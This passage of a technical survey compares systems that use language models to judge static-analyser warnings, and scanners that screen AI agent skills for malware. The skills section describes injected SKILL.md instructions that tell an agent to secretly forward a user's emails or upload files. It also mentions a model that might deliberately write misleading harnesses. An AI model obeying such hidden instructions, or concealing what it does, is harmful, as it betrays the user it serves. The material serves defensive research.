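The first group needs a more precise analyser, which would probably be slower. Better models of kernel functions would help with the second group, and an earlier entry point would help with the third.

Evident's overall accuracy is also lower than that of the other systems, except with GPT-5.4 mini. But accuracy gives equal weight to a lost bug and a kept false alarm. A program that discarded all 200 warnings would score 80%, higher than any system in the test. Evident's lower accuracy is therefore weak evidence against it, and the 58 false alarms are a stronger reason for criticism.

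Evident's narrow scope is probably the strongest reason for caution. It has been tested only on C code from Android drivers, with warnings that trace untrusted numbers to a dangerous operation. The path check needs a reported value flow, which many warnings lack. Using Evident on other software would require new stand-ins for that software's library functions, and using it on another language would require a different sound analyser. Li and colleagues also assume that the model is trying to do the task, but a model that deliberately wrote a misleading harness could exploit the gaps in the checks.

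### Programs that trigger the error

If Eva can't rule out an error, the warning may be real or false. A program that makes the error happen can confirm that the bug is real, since one bad execution is enough. Klieber and colleagues had a model write such trigger programs for some of their warnings. A validity check rejected every trigger aimed at a false alarm, so a trigger that passes the check is strong evidence of a real bug.

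The validity check is essential because a program can appear to succeed without demonstrating the reported error. *PoC-Gym*, a system that writes attacks on known Java vulnerabilities, tests whether each attack runs to the end, shows a sign of success and reaches the sink. Many of its attacks looked valid when they ran but never reached the vulnerable code. In 338 runs, 65 attacks reached it, covering 12 of the 20 vulnerabilities.

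Triggers that work inside a harness need another test. Shafiuzzaman, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Symbolic Execution with Static Analysis and LLMs for Vulnerability Discovery*, describe SAILOR, which also has a model write a harness for each warning, but uses it to find bugs. It works in four stages:

1. CodeQL issues warnings about ten C and C++ projects.
2. A model writes a harness for each warning and revises it when it fails to compile or to reach the suspicious line.
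3. KLEE, a symbolic execution tool, searches the harness for inputs that cause a memory error.
4. SAILOR runs the original code on those inputs, with a tool that detects invalid memory accesses.

From 87,385 warnings, KLEE triggered 1,345 errors inside harnesses, but only 421 led to a crash in the original code. Most of the other 924 were inconclusive, and 19 were crashes in code that the model invented to replace parts of the project. SAILOR's harnesses replace more of the program than Evident's do. For example, the model may cut a structure with more than 40 fields down to three. This makes errors easier to find, including errors that the real program can't have.

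Running the original code removes many of these mistakes, though perhaps not all. The last stage still uses a small program derived from the model's harness, and this program can call an internal function directly with data structures that the model set up. A crash then confirms a bug only if the rest of the project could pass the function such data. In Shafiuzzaman and colleagues' main example, CodeQL warns about a copy on line 2699 of a file in GNU Binutils, a set of tools for program files, but the crash in the original code is an invalid read on line 2286. That read may well be a bug, but it doesn't show whether the warning about line 2699 is correct.

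A valid trigger should therefore cause the reported error at the reported place, in the original code, from a state that the program can reach. The last condition is the hardest to check for internal functions. A trigger that starts from the program's normal entry point meets this condition but is harder to write.

Failing to find a trigger is much weaker evidence. SAILOR labels a warning as a likely false positive if the harness reaches the suspicious line but causes no error after 15 further revisions. This rule can help decide when to stop searching, but it doesn't justify discarding the warning. On OpenSSL, SAILOR found no bugs because none of its harnesses compiled, while a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 found five in the same code.

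The difference between the two directions is large even with a good trigger writer. Suppose 24% of warnings are real, as at Tencent, and the system produces a valid trigger for 60% of real bugs and for no false alarms. A warning with a valid trigger is then certain to be real. Without one, the probability that it is real falls only from 24% to

(0.24 × 0.4) ÷ (0.24 × 0.4 + 0.76) ≈ 11%.

That is still well above the 0.8% at which discarding a warning began to save time in the earlier example. A team could try to write triggers for the warnings that Evident keeps and first read the warnings that have a valid trigger. The others would stay in the list, because neither Eva nor a failed attempt at a trigger has shown them to be false.

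## What is gained and lost by leaving the analyser unchanged

Because the analyser and the adjudicator share only a file of warnings, a team can change one without rebuilding the other. It can also start without labelled data and switch the adjudicator off if something goes wrong. However, the model works only on what the analyser reports, so bugs that trigger no warning are still missed. Much of what the analyser computed about the program is also not passed to the model.

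### Replacing either part

Several systems work with more than one analyser. Evident takes warnings from Suture and CodeQL, with an adapter for each. Memoir, Guan and colleagues' system that stores past false alarms, judged warnings from both CodeQL and XCheck without retraining. IRIS works only with CodeQL, and was ruled out at Tencent because CodeQL needs code that compiles.

That obstacle is now smaller for C and C++, because since October 2025 any CodeQL user can scan such projects without building them (GitHub, 2025). During the trial period, this worked without manual help for over 70% of more than 10,000 repositories. A team whose second stage reads ordinary CodeQL reports gets an improvement like this by installing the new version, whereas a team that had altered CodeQL's engine would first have to carry its changes over.

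But compatible parts don't necessarily work well together. At Tencent, GPT-4o kept more real bugs than Claude Opus 4 when both ran in LLM4SA, but fewer when both ran in LLM4PFA. The best pairing can also depend on the type of weakness, as DeepSeek Chat did better with an agent on some types and without one on others.

Prompts also need adjusting to the model. In an interview by Zorz (2026), *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits*, the GitHub security researcher Peter Stöckli explains that the best way to divide an audit into tasks can differ between models. Earlier models needed more instructions, while current ones can do worse with too many, so his team tests prompts against each other and drops any instruction that doesn't help. Stöckli's agents search for bugs instead of judging warnings, but adjudicators also depend on long instructions, and BugLens's instructions made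 two of six models lose many more bugs. Swapping the model may take minutes, but finding out whether the new one discards more bugs requires another test on a large set of known bugs.

### Doing without labelled data

A language model can judge warnings without training on examples from the company that uses it. Older detectors can't be relied on to do this, as Du and colleagues found when they tried four at Tencent. Devign and ReGVD are neural networks that work on graphs of the code, and LLMAO and LineVul are small language models trained further to find faults.

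| Detector | Bug retention | False-alarm removal |
|---|---|---|
| Devign | 61% | 34% |
| ReGVD | 87% | 19% |
| LLMAO | 67% | 26% |
| LineVul | 0% | 100% |

The two percentages in each row add up to between 93 and 106. Guessing would give about 100, so none of the detectors did clearly better than chance. LineVul probably dismissed every warning because most of the functions in its training data were harmless. Devign's published scores are consistent only if about 37% of the warnings it judged were real, compared with 24% in the whole set, so it may have judged only some of them. Language models with plain prompts did only slightly better than the detectors, but LLM4PFA with Claude Opus 4 reached a sum of 182.

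The comparison slightly disadvantages the older detectors. Du and colleagues used them as published, trained on other people's code, because no company's warnings are publicly available for training. The result is good evidence that a team without labels should prefer a language model, but it provides little evidence about what a team could achieve by training on its own labels.

One small experiment suggests that the gain may be modest. Panov, Shimchik and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing precision of static code analysis using large language models*, trained an open model, Phind-CodeLlama, on 278 labelled warnings about resource leaks, which occur when a program fails to release something like an open file. They tested it on 150 warnings from other projects, 116 of them real:

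| Training | Real bugs discarded, of 116 | False alarms removed, of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4 |
| 4 passes over the examples | 0 | 2 |
| 6 passes | 7 | 8 |
| 8 passes | 11 | 10 |

Training for six passes improved both numbers, but only by three or four warnings, and six could be identified as the right number only from the test results. Longer training mainly made the model dismiss more warnings of both kinds.

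A team that can build an adjudicator without labels can start filtering warnings on the first day, but it still needs labels to test the adjudicator. Without a set of known bugs, the team can't tell how many real bugs it is filtering out.

### Tracing and undoing mistakes

If customers run into a bug that the team never saw, the team can search for it in the analyser's original report. If the report contains a warning about the bug, the adjudicator discarded it, and the stored prompt shows which code the model was given. If there is no warning, the analyser missed the bug. The cause is harder to find when a model has helped to configure the analysis, because a missing warning could be due to the analyser's algorithm or to a sink that the model failed to list. The team can also switch the adjudicator off and return to the full list of warnings the same day, provided the design passes the output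 test, the strictest of the three tests for "unmodified".

Knowing which stage failed doesn't help much if a provider keeps updating the model, and the customer may not even know which model it is. GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests*, the documentation for its AI Scan service, says that users don't need to select a model and that the supported languages and types of flaw may change. AI Scan uses a language model to find security flaws, not to judge another analyser's warnings, but a company could sell an adjudicator on the same terms. If a warning then disappeared between two scans of the same code, the team couldn't tell whether the provider had changed the model or the same model had answered differently.

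Running an open model on the team's own computers avoids this. Panov and colleagues at the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming (ISP RAS) in Moscow did so mainly because their users' code is often a trade secret. They also set the model's randomness to zero to make the results repeatable. However, the quality of the judgements was limited. Their best model of moderate size, with 32 billion parameters, took about an hour to judge 1,140 warnings of three types, and it kept 90% of the real bugs and removed 51% of the false alarms. Newer open models would probably do better, but the team would have to decide when to upgrade and test each one.

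### Bugs that never produce a warning

An adjudicator can only shorten the analyser's list. Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026), in *Beyond Static Guarantees*, looked for bugs that such a list leaves out. They collected 1,355 Python files from three sets of security-related code and processed them in three steps:

1. Two static analysers, Bandit and Semgrep, scanned every file. They issued no warning about 654 of them.
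2. An agent running on OpenAI's gpt-5.4-nano read each of these files five times and listed possible weaknesses. A suspicion counted if it came up in at least three runs. There were 394, in 235 files.
3. A second agent, running on the same model, wrote attacks for each suspicion and tried them on the code in an isolated container. The weakness counted as confirmed if at least three of five runs demonstrated it.

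The agents confirmed 120 weaknesses in 83 files, or 12.7% of the files that had passed both Bandit and Semgrep. A model that only judged the two analysers' warnings would have found none of these weaknesses, however good it was, because there were no warnings in those files to judge.

RedCode, a collection of deliberately risky code, supplied 106 of the 120 confirmed weaknesses, so the 12.7% is not an estimate for ordinary software. On SecurityEval, a set of hand-picked programming tasks, the agents confirmed only two of 37 suspicions. Pourleyli and colleagues point out that one model both proposed and confirmed the weaknesses, so it could have repeated its own mistakes. It confirmed all 29 suspicions in two categories about weak random numbers, where a "successful attack" may only show that the program uses a generator not meant for security. But the second agent attacked only what the first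 had suspected, so the files may contain further bugs.

Neither analyser warned about weak password hashing in any of the 1,355 files, although the agents confirmed nine cases. The cause looks more like a missing rule than a failure to follow the code, so adding a rule might be enough to fix it. Bandit did warn about other weaknesses, such as requests that use up a server's memory, elsewhere in the collection, but it missed the cases the agents found. However, the agents needed about 29 hours for all the files, while the two analysers needed 77 seconds.

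A team can run such a search alongside the analyser without changing either, as AI Scan does. GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests generally available* (2026) describes a version that checks proposed code changes in languages and frameworks that CodeQL doesn't cover, such as PHP, shell scripts and Dockerfiles. Its warnings carry an "AI" label and can't block a change. This is sensible while their accuracy is uncertain, but it also lets developers ignore a real bug. The scan skips changes from forks, the copies of a project through which outsiders usually contribute.

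Two weeks later, GitHub's *AI Scan for repositories in public preview* (2026) introduced a version that searches a whole repository and also looks for flaws that rules can miss in languages CodeQL does cover. An agent decides which code to examine within a fixed time budget, so it can find nothing without having read all the code. AI Scan leaves out issues that CodeQL already reports, so if a team also used an adjudicator that wrongly dismissed a CodeQL warning, AI Scan might skip the same bug.

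The earlier product rule can include such a search. Let *a* again be the share of real bugs that the analyser reports and *r* the adjudicator's bug retention. If the search finds a share *s* of the bugs that the analyser misses, the reader receives

*a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *s*.

Suppose the analyser reports half the bugs, the adjudicator keeps 95% of those, and the search finds 30% of the bugs the analyser missed. The reader then receives 62.5% of all bugs, compared with 47.5% without the search. Even with a perfect adjudicator, the reader would receive only 50% without the search. If the analyser reported 95% of the bugs, the same search would add just 1.5 percentage points, and the adjudicator's losses would matter more. The search also produces its own false alarms, which someone has to read.

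### What the analyser knew but didn't report

While looking for errors, an analyser works out many facts about a program, such as whether a function can return null. Most of these facts don't appear in its report, so the model has to work them out again from the code, if it has the code.

Panov and colleagues added a module to SharpChecker, an industrial analyser for C#, that saves some of these facts for the model. Two kinds matter most here:

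- The syntax tree records where each function, loop and condition begins and ends. With it, the system can cut out complete blocks of code instead of a fixed number of lines.
- Function summaries record what each function does, for instance whether it can return null, which exceptions it throws and under what conditions, and whether it closes a file it receives.

SharpChecker's summaries refer to values by internal names such as `m3735`, which are meaningless to a model, so the module first replaces them with the names of variables in the code. It also simplifies conditions that are too complex for the model to follow, or marks them as unknown.

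Panov and colleagues tested this on labelled warnings from 15 open-source projects. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model, and leaves out answers that the system couldn't interpret. In each pair, the first number is real bugs discarded and the second is false alarms removed.

| Type of warning | Real bugs, false alarms at the start | Surrounding lines only | Complete blocks along the reported route | Blocks and summaries |
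|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource leak | 374, 54 | 41, 17 | 34, 17 | 13, 20 |
| Null pointer | 331, 115 | 64, 75 | 46, 76 | 35, 61 |
| Unreachable code | 445, 184 | 210, 104 | 182, 96 | 165, 77 |
| Integer overflow | 152, 114 | 29, 71 | 30, 74 | 28, 77 |

The summaries helped most with resource leaks, where the model discarded 21 fewer bugs and removed three more false alarms. This makes sense because whether a file stays open often depends on what another function does with it. For null pointers and unreachable code, the summaries mostly made the model less likely to dismiss any warning. It discarded 11 fewer null-pointer bugs but also removed 15 fewer false alarms. This trade is still worthwhile if missing a bug does much more harm than spending a few minutes reading a false alarm. For integer overflow, the summaries made almost no difference. Panov and colleagues suspect that the summaries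 lacked the facts that matter for this type of bug.

For null pointers, more than half of the reduction in discarded bugs came from giving the model complete blocks, before it received any summaries. A second stage can produce these blocks without changing the analyser, because the ordinary report includes the route and separate tools can build a syntax tree. These tools are somewhat less accurate, for example when they don't know a project's build settings. Only the summaries require access to the analyser's internals.

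Giving a model more facts can also lead it to discard more real bugs. With the same summaries, Phind-CodeLlama discarded 112 of the 331 null-pointer bugs, up from 25 without them. Panov and colleagues note that the summaries are highly reliable but not always correct. A summary's claim that a function never returns null needs a separate check, because Liu and Gao's models tended to accept such assurances.

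### Remembering past false alarms

In the basic design, the model judges each warning without using its earlier verdicts. If a web framework makes user input harmless before displaying it, and the analyser doesn't know this, it will warn about many pages. The model has to recognise the same protection every time, and could fail each time. Guan and colleagues report that one such protection accounts for over 30% of the false alarms about cross-site scripting in their Java projects.

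Memoir stores the reason for a false alarm so that it can use it again. One of Guan and colleagues' examples is a program that reads a file name from a web request:

```
name = request.getParameter("file");
safe = switch (name) {
    case "report" -> "report.pdf";
    case "log"    -> "server.log";
    default       -> "default.txt";
};
return readFile(safe);    // warning: user controls the path
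```

The user can only choose between three fixed files, so the warning is false. The same reasoning applies if the `switch` chooses a system command instead of a file. Memoir builds its memory from past false alarms like this one:

1. A model notes why each warning was false.
2. The system groups warnings with similar reasons, even if the code looks different.
3. It turns each group into one entry. The entry describes the condition that makes the code safe, the operation that stops the untrusted data, some examples, and rules for checking whether the entry applies.

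For a new warning, Memoir retrieves the five most relevant entries and checks whether the safety condition holds in the new code. In the example, the check should fail if the `default` branch returns `name` itself, because the user could then request any file. Only entries that pass the check go to the model that gives the verdict. When Guan and colleagues removed this check, precision among dismissals on the public test set fell from 97.7% to 92.4%.

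The memory doesn't protect real bugs. On the public test set, the GPT-4o version that removed every false alarm also discarded three of the six real bugs. The results from Tencent look worse. Guan and colleagues give the number of false alarms and the precision, *p*, before and after filtering, and from these one can work out the number of real bugs:

real bugs = false alarms × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

| Analyser | False alarms, before and after | Precision, before and after | Implied real bugs, before and after |
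|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 30, 6 | 42%, 68% | 22, 13 |
| XCheck | 149, 8 | 65%, 85% | 277, 45 |

If the published figures are right, Memoir discarded about 232 real bugs from XCheck's list while removing 141 false alarms. Precision rose despite this loss because Memoir removed a larger share of the false alarms than of the real bugs. Guan and colleagues caution that neither precision nor false-alarm removal proves that the real bugs survive, and they recommend the system as an aid to expert review in high-risk settings.

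A memory can also reinforce the system's mistakes, because the system will use a stored wrong dismissal as support for dismissing similar bugs. Guan and colleagues compare updating the memory with and without checking each new entry. The system dismissed every real bug without the check and half of them with it. These numbers deserve little weight, since Guan and colleagues call the comparison an "illustrative scenario" and discuss what would follow "if the actual results show the same pattern". The danger is still plausible, and the obvious precaution is to store only false alarms that a person has confirmed.

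A team that can edit the analyser's rules can often remove false warnings more simply, without a model. Once it adds a rule that a certain function makes data safe, all the warnings caused by the lack of that rule disappear on the next run. A mistaken rule hides real bugs just as widely, but anyone can read and correct it.

### Putting the model's knowledge into the analysis

Some systems use the model before or during the analysis to help find bugs the analyser would have missed. In IRIS, by Li, Dutta and Naik, the model gives CodeQL the library functions that pass on untrusted data, as well as sources and sinks. According to Panov and colleagues, this more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities found. IRIS also has the model judge the resulting warnings. With GPT-4, a lower estimate of precision rose from 10% to 15%, and a manual check of 50 warnings put it at 54%. With the other models,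 IRIS found more vulnerabilities, but a smaller share of its warnings were real.

KNighter and TyPatch learn from bugs that developers have already fixed. A fix in the Linux kernel often reveals a mistake that other drivers contain too. KNighter has a model read the fix and write a complete checker, an extension for the Clang Static Analyzer that searches for the same mistake. Wang, Li and Li (2026), in *TyPatch*, argue that this asks too much of the model, and they illustrate the problem with a fix to a hardware-monitoring driver. Simplified, the faulty code was:

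```
dev->sensors = devm_kzalloc(...);   // returns null if memory runs out
sensor = dev->sensors;
sensor->type = TEMPERATURE;         // crashes if sensor is null
```

To find this mistake elsewhere, a checker must recognise that `dev->sensors` and `sensor` refer to the same memory, and that a null test makes the pointer safe to use only on the branch where it isn't null. In all 20 attempts, KNighter's plan identified the missing test and the checker compiled, but only two of the checkers distinguished the faulty driver from the fixed one. One of the others recorded the unchecked memory under one internal name and looked it up under another, so it stopped tracking the memory at the second line.

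TyPatch has the model write only a short rule, and a shared analyser does the rest. For this mistake, the rule describes how the state of the pointer changes:

| State | Event | New state |
|---|---|---|
| untracked | `devm_kzalloc` returns | may be null |
| may be null | the program takes the branch for "not null" | not null |
| may be null | the program uses the pointer | error |

The shared analyser follows the pointer through copies and function calls in the same way for every rule. Once the rules exist, a scan needs no further calls to the model, whereas an adjudicator needs more calls as the number of warnings grows.

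Wang and colleagues ran both systems on 38 fixes from KNighter's own benchmark and scanned Linux 6.16 with the results:

| Model | System | Fixes turned into a rule or checker | Tokens used, in millions | Warnings | Real bugs among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | TyPatch | 31 | 0.85 | 4,584 | 214 |
| GPT-5.5 | KNighter | 27 | 7.28 | 4,804 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | TyPatch | 25 | 0.98 | 1,735 | 158 |
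| DeepSeek-v4-pro | KNighter | 23 | 9.88 | 2,178 | 58 |

TyPatch did better than KNighter on every measure. However, TyPatch's developers ran the comparison, and they counted the warnings before any later filtering, so KNighter's precision in full use could be higher. KNighter's approach is also more general, because a program can search for anything, whereas TyPatch's rules can't express numeric limits. When a fix depends on the size of a buffer, TyPatch is supposed to produce no rule.

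In a larger experiment with 100 fixes and three models, TyPatch found 559 different bugs in the kernel, and kernel developers have confirmed 121 of them. An adjudicator behind an existing analyser could not have added any of these. People can also check the rules. Wang and colleagues compared all 249 rules with the original fixes and found 13 that didn't match. Those 13 had produced 340 warnings, only one of which was a real bug, so reviewing the short rules first would have saved people from reading hundreds of false warnings.

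Mistakes in these designs usually do less damage than an adjudicator's. If a model invents a sink or writes a bad rule, the team gets extra false alarms. If it overlooks a sink, the analyser finds no more than it would have found without the model. Either way, the existing warnings stay in the list as long as the new rules supplement the old ones. A model that also decides which functions make data safe would be more dangerous, because it could remove warnings.

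### Choosing between the designs

An adjudicator behind an unmodified analyser is the best choice when the analyser already finds the bugs that matter but raises too many false alarms. It is often the only choice for a team that buys its analyser and can't change it. A company that develops its own analyser, as ISP RAS does, can also export function summaries, starting with the warning types that depend on what other functions do. Memoir's approach suits teams with many reviewed warnings and a few recurring causes, but the losses at Tencent are a reason to use it to sort or label warnings rather than discard them.

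If the analyser misses bugs because it lacks information about a project's libraries, a better adjudicator won't help, and IRIS's approach is more promising. If the same mistake keeps appearing in new places, a TyPatch-style rule can search for it in every scan. A generated checker is worth the extra resources only for mistakes that such rules can't express. For languages that no available analyser covers, a separate search like AI Scan is the practical option.

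The designs can also work together, and TyPatch probably needs an adjudicator more than most analysers do. With Claude Opus 4.8, its rules produced 5,655 warnings, only 429 of them real. At ten minutes each, reading them all would take about 940 hours. An adjudicator that kept 90% of the real bugs and removed 90% of the false alarms would leave about 909 warnings, or 150 hours of reading, and would lose about 43 of the bugs. For a team that could never spare 940 hours, that loss is worth accepting, because without the generated rules it might not have found the other 386 bugs.

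## Screening AI agent skills and formal benchmarks

The errors discussed so far are fairly well defined. For example, a program either can or can't write past the end of an array. Developers also run language models after fixed rules to answer vaguer questions, such as whether an add-on for an AI agent is malicious.

### Skills and their scanners

An agent skill is a folder that extends an AI agent such as Claude Code. It contains a file of plain-language instructions, `SKILL.md`, and often scripts and settings. The agent reads the instructions when a task calls for them and can run the scripts with all the user's permissions. Anyone can publish a skill, and large directories simply list what they find on GitHub.

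Some skills abuse this access. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one called `math-calculator` that gives an attacker control of the user's computer. Another, an email skill, contains plain-English instructions that tell the agent to copy messages to the attacker and not to mention it. Of the 632 flaws that Liu and colleagues labelled in malicious skills, 84.2% were in `SKILL.md` and 8.5% in program code.

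Cisco publishes an open-source scanner for skills. According to Cisco's *Architecture*, fixed rules run first, for instance to find known text patterns and follow data through shell commands. A language model then analyses the skill using the first phase's results. This resembles the two-stage design, except that the model can add warnings of its own, which an adjudicator can't do. Cisco's *FAQ* describes a separate, optional "meta-analyzer" that does work as an adjudicator, reviewing all the warnings and filtering out likely false ones. The two comparisons below tested the scanner with the first model stage, not the meta-analyzer.

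### What the model stage adds

*The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, November 2026) compared scanners on 80 malicious and 60 benign skills. YARA and Microsoft's OSS-Detect-Backdoor are general tools for finding malicious code.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught, of 80 | Benign skills wrongly flagged, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 26 | 17 |
| YARA | 73 | 49 |
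| Cisco, rules only | 73 | 33 |
| Cisco, rules and Qwen3 8B | 68 | 40 |
| Truong-Le and colleagues' own system | 68 | 5 |

With its model stage on, Cisco's scanner caught 85% of malicious skills, down from 91% without it, and its false positives rose from 33 to 40.

Truong-Le and colleagues scored the two setups differently, which may explain the lower detection rate. With rules only, they counted a skill as flagged if it had at least one warning. With the model on, they used the scanner's overall verdict, which can be "safe" despite warnings. The scanner rated one malicious skill, `emotion-bird`, safe despite issuing several medium-severity warnings. If the model only adds warnings, turning it on couldn't have reduced the number of malicious skills caught under the rules-only criterion.

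The rules warned about only 33 of the benign skills, so at least seven of the 40 wrong flags must have come from the model. Qwen3 8B is small, and a stronger model might have done better.

In *SKILLLITE*, Ou, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran Cisco's scanner with another small model, Gemma4 E4B, on three larger collections. They also tested that model alone and as part of their own system, SkillLite. In each pair, the first figure is the share of malicious skills caught and the second is the share of benign skills wrongly flagged.

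| Collection | Cisco, rules only | Cisco, rules and model | Model alone | SkillLite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalSkillBench | 26% / 12% | 91% / 46% | 47% / 0.4% | 87% / 5% |
| SkillTrustBench | 71% / 14% | 95% / 44% | 64% / 16% | 96% / 5% |
| MaliciousAgentSkillsBench | 7% / 4% | 82% / 26% | 4% / 2% | 74% / 5% |

Here the model stage raised both figures on every collection. The rules alone caught far fewer malicious skills than they did in November. A difference in the skills tested is unlikely to be the main reason, because half of the malicious skills in Truong-Le and colleagues' corpus came from MalSkillBench. The scanner's version or the criterion for flagging a skill probably differed.

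On MalSkillBench, the scanner caught 26% of the malicious skills without the model and 91% with it. A model that only judged the scanner's existing warnings could not have caught more than 26%.

### Why the code can't settle the question

Truong-Le and colleagues' system flagged five benign skills, including `research-lookup`, which searches for information through an online service. Its instructions include a command that downloads and immediately runs a setup script from the vendor. Its code reads a secret key from the computer's settings and sends it to an outside server.

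Malicious skills do both of these things, but here the setup command is part of the vendor's documented installation, and the server needs the key to identify who is making the request. In its report, the system labelled the command both a harmless setup step, with a confidence of 100, and remote code execution, with a confidence of 92. It also described the use of the key as data theft. Its final verdict was "malware", with a score of 92 out of 100, although a trial run had produced no evidence of an attack.

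The facts about the code weren't in dispute. In the notation used for program errors, *φ* could be the condition that the script is sending a secret key to another computer, which an analyser could check soundly. But whether the user would have agreed to this can't be expressed as a condition on the program's state. The same code would be theft in a skill that claims to rename photos. Liu and colleagues' definition of "malicious" therefore requires signs of intentional abuse as well as a dangerous behaviour.

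Attacks written in ordinary language are even harder to analyse, because the effect of an instruction depends on the agent that reads it. An analyser therefore has no fixed set of executions to over-approximate. It could avoid missing attacks by flagging every skill that uses the network, runs commands or contains instructions, but that would be useless.

The rules in these scanners come with no claim of soundness. The documentation for Cisco's *Skill Scanner* states that a scan without findings doesn't mean there is no risk, and that coverage is "inherently incomplete". A second stage therefore has no soundness guarantee to preserve, but it can still discard correct warnings about malicious skills, so its retention rate matters as much as before.

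### Choosing the evidence

If the model has to do most of the judging, the evidence it receives matters a great deal. Truong-Le and colleagues tested this by keeping their models the same and changing only the evidence:

| Evidence | Malicious skills caught, of 80 | Benign skills wrongly flagged, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's files | 54 | 21 |
| Files and rule matches | 28 | 3 |
| Files and a record of a trial run | 63 | 5 |
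| Files, rule matches and trial run | 68 | 5 |

Adding the rule matches alone cut the number of malicious skills caught almost in half. The rules came from general collections for finding malware, so they may have matched little of what was wrong with a skill. The models may then have deferred to the rules, taking a weak set of matches as a sign that the skill was safe. They also finished in a median of 95 seconds instead of 320, which suggests that they investigated less themselves.

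The record of the trial run was far more useful. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried each skill in an isolated container while other tools logged its network traffic and file changes. The agent had instructions to skip anything harmful and note what it skipped and why. The record therefore includes a stronger model's judgements, so the improvement can't be credited to observed behaviour alone. The comparison with Cisco's scanner is also uneven, because Truong-Le and colleagues' system used a 122-billion-parameter model for its final verdicts.

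SkillLite gets good results from a small model by giving it less to read:

1. Fixed rules search all the files for sensitive operations, hidden code and attempts to control the agent.
2. The model reads `SKILL.md` and lists the skill's purpose and the abilities it should need.
3. The system attaches the surrounding code to each rule match and combines the results into a report.
4. The model decides whether the purpose justifies the behaviour in the report.

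For example, a skill that deploys software can be expected to use the network and run commands, but not one that formats documents. Ou and colleagues removed parts of the system to see how much each contributed. On SkillTrustBench, the full system caught 96% of malicious skills, compared with 33% without the rule matches and 29% without the inferred purpose. When the model had no purpose to compare against, it cleared most malicious skills and 99.8% of benign ones.

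The weakness of this approach is that the attacker writes `SKILL.md`. Ou and colleagues report that on skills collected in the wild, SkillLite mainly missed attacks whose behaviour appeared to fit the declared purpose. Liu and colleagues found an attack that would be easy to miss in this way. Someone had copied a legitimate presentation-making skill and added three lines to its 484, including an instruction to run a "backup script" that uploaded the user's files to an outside server. A backup is a plausible feature of such a skill, so a model would need to know who controls the server to recognise the attack.

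### Reading the surrounding project

Many skills are part of a larger software project, which can explain behaviour that looks suspicious in the skill alone. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 skills and compared the verdicts of several scanners. The share of skills flagged ranged from 3.8% to 41.9%, depending on the scanner and the marketplace. Of the 27,111 skills that five scanners had all checked, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 33 were flagged by all five.

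Holzbauer and colleagues then gave a model part of the project surrounding each skill that both Cisco's scanner and their own GPT-5.3 analysis had flagged. The model read up to 200 lines of the skill's instructions and the project's description, and up to 100 lines from each of three other files. Of 2,887 combinations of a skill and a project, 15 (0.52%) remained suspicious. The check cost about one cent per combination.

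This is good evidence that scanners raise many false alarms, but it doesn't show that the other 2,872 skills were safe. Holzbauer and colleagues counted a case as suspicious if the skill fitted its project and the project itself looked suspicious. A malicious skill slipped into a legitimate project would not be counted. They also acknowledge that an attacker can write a convincing project around a malicious skill.

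Two reviewers looked at 18 of the flagged projects and judged all of them benign. With 18 cases, up to 15% of the flagged projects could still be malicious at 95% confidence. The study didn't run the check on skills known to be malicious, so we don't know how many of those the check would wrongly clear.

A correct verdict can also go out of date. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills whose marketplace entries pointed to seven abandoned GitHub addresses that someone else could have taken over. A new owner could have replaced a skill after a scanner had approved it.

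### Where 99.6% precision comes from

The best published figure for screening skills comes from Liu and colleagues' study of February 2026. They report a precision of 99.6% for their full pipeline and at most 1.1% for Cisco's rules. The pipeline contained much more than rules and a model:

| Step | Skills left |
|---|---|
| Collect skills from two public directories | 98,380 |
| Search for 14 suspicious patterns, with GPT-5.2 reading the instructions | 4,287 |
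| Run each candidate in a container with fake passwords and keys, and watch what it does | 762 |
| Have two researchers independently review the logs and code | 157 |

The researchers manually reviewed the 762 skills that the automated steps had left, rejecting 605 and confirming 157 (about 21%) as malicious. Most of the rejected skills were harmless tools that do security-related work, such as password managers and programs for testing a network's defences. The directories later removed all 157 malicious skills, which supports the researchers' judgement.

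The 99.6% comes from a separate test on 150 malicious and 150 benign skills. The malicious ones came from the 157 that the pipeline had already confirmed, and the benign ones had matched none of its patterns. A pipeline will almost certainly do well on cases it helped select, and the test left out the harmless but suspicious-looking tools that cause most of the difficulty.

The 1.1%, by contrast, applies to the whole collection, where only 0.16% of skills were confirmed as malicious. On MalSkillBench, where about half the skills are malicious, 66% of the skills that Cisco's scanner flagged with its model on were malicious. If the scanner caught the same share of malicious skills and wrongly flagged the same share of harmless ones in a collection with 0.16% malicious skills, its precision would be about 0.3%. SkillLite's precision would fall from 94% to under 3%. A directory that automatically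 removed every flagged skill would remove mostly harmless ones.

Cisco's rules raise many avoidable false alarms. Liu and colleagues found that the rules flagged `re.compile()`, an ordinary Python function for text patterns, because its name resembles that of a function that can run code. The rules also treated made-up passwords in test files as leaked ones.

But the 1.1% limit assumes that only the 157 confirmed skills are malicious. Liu and colleagues reviewed 413 of the 4,130 rejected candidates and concluded that 93.2% were "dormant malware", with triggers that hadn't fired within the 60-second run. If they are right, the collection contains thousands more malicious skills, and the precision of Cisco's rules could be many times higher. Otherwise, two careful reviewers misjudged hundreds of skills after reading them. Either way, the labels are much less certain than a precision of 99.6%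 suggests.

### Suspect statements in Lean benchmarks

The same combination of rules and a model works on a better-defined question in mathematics. Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a form that a computer can check step by step. Some AI benchmarks contain Lean statements for systems to prove. Lean's kernel, which checks proofs, can guarantee that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches the original problem.

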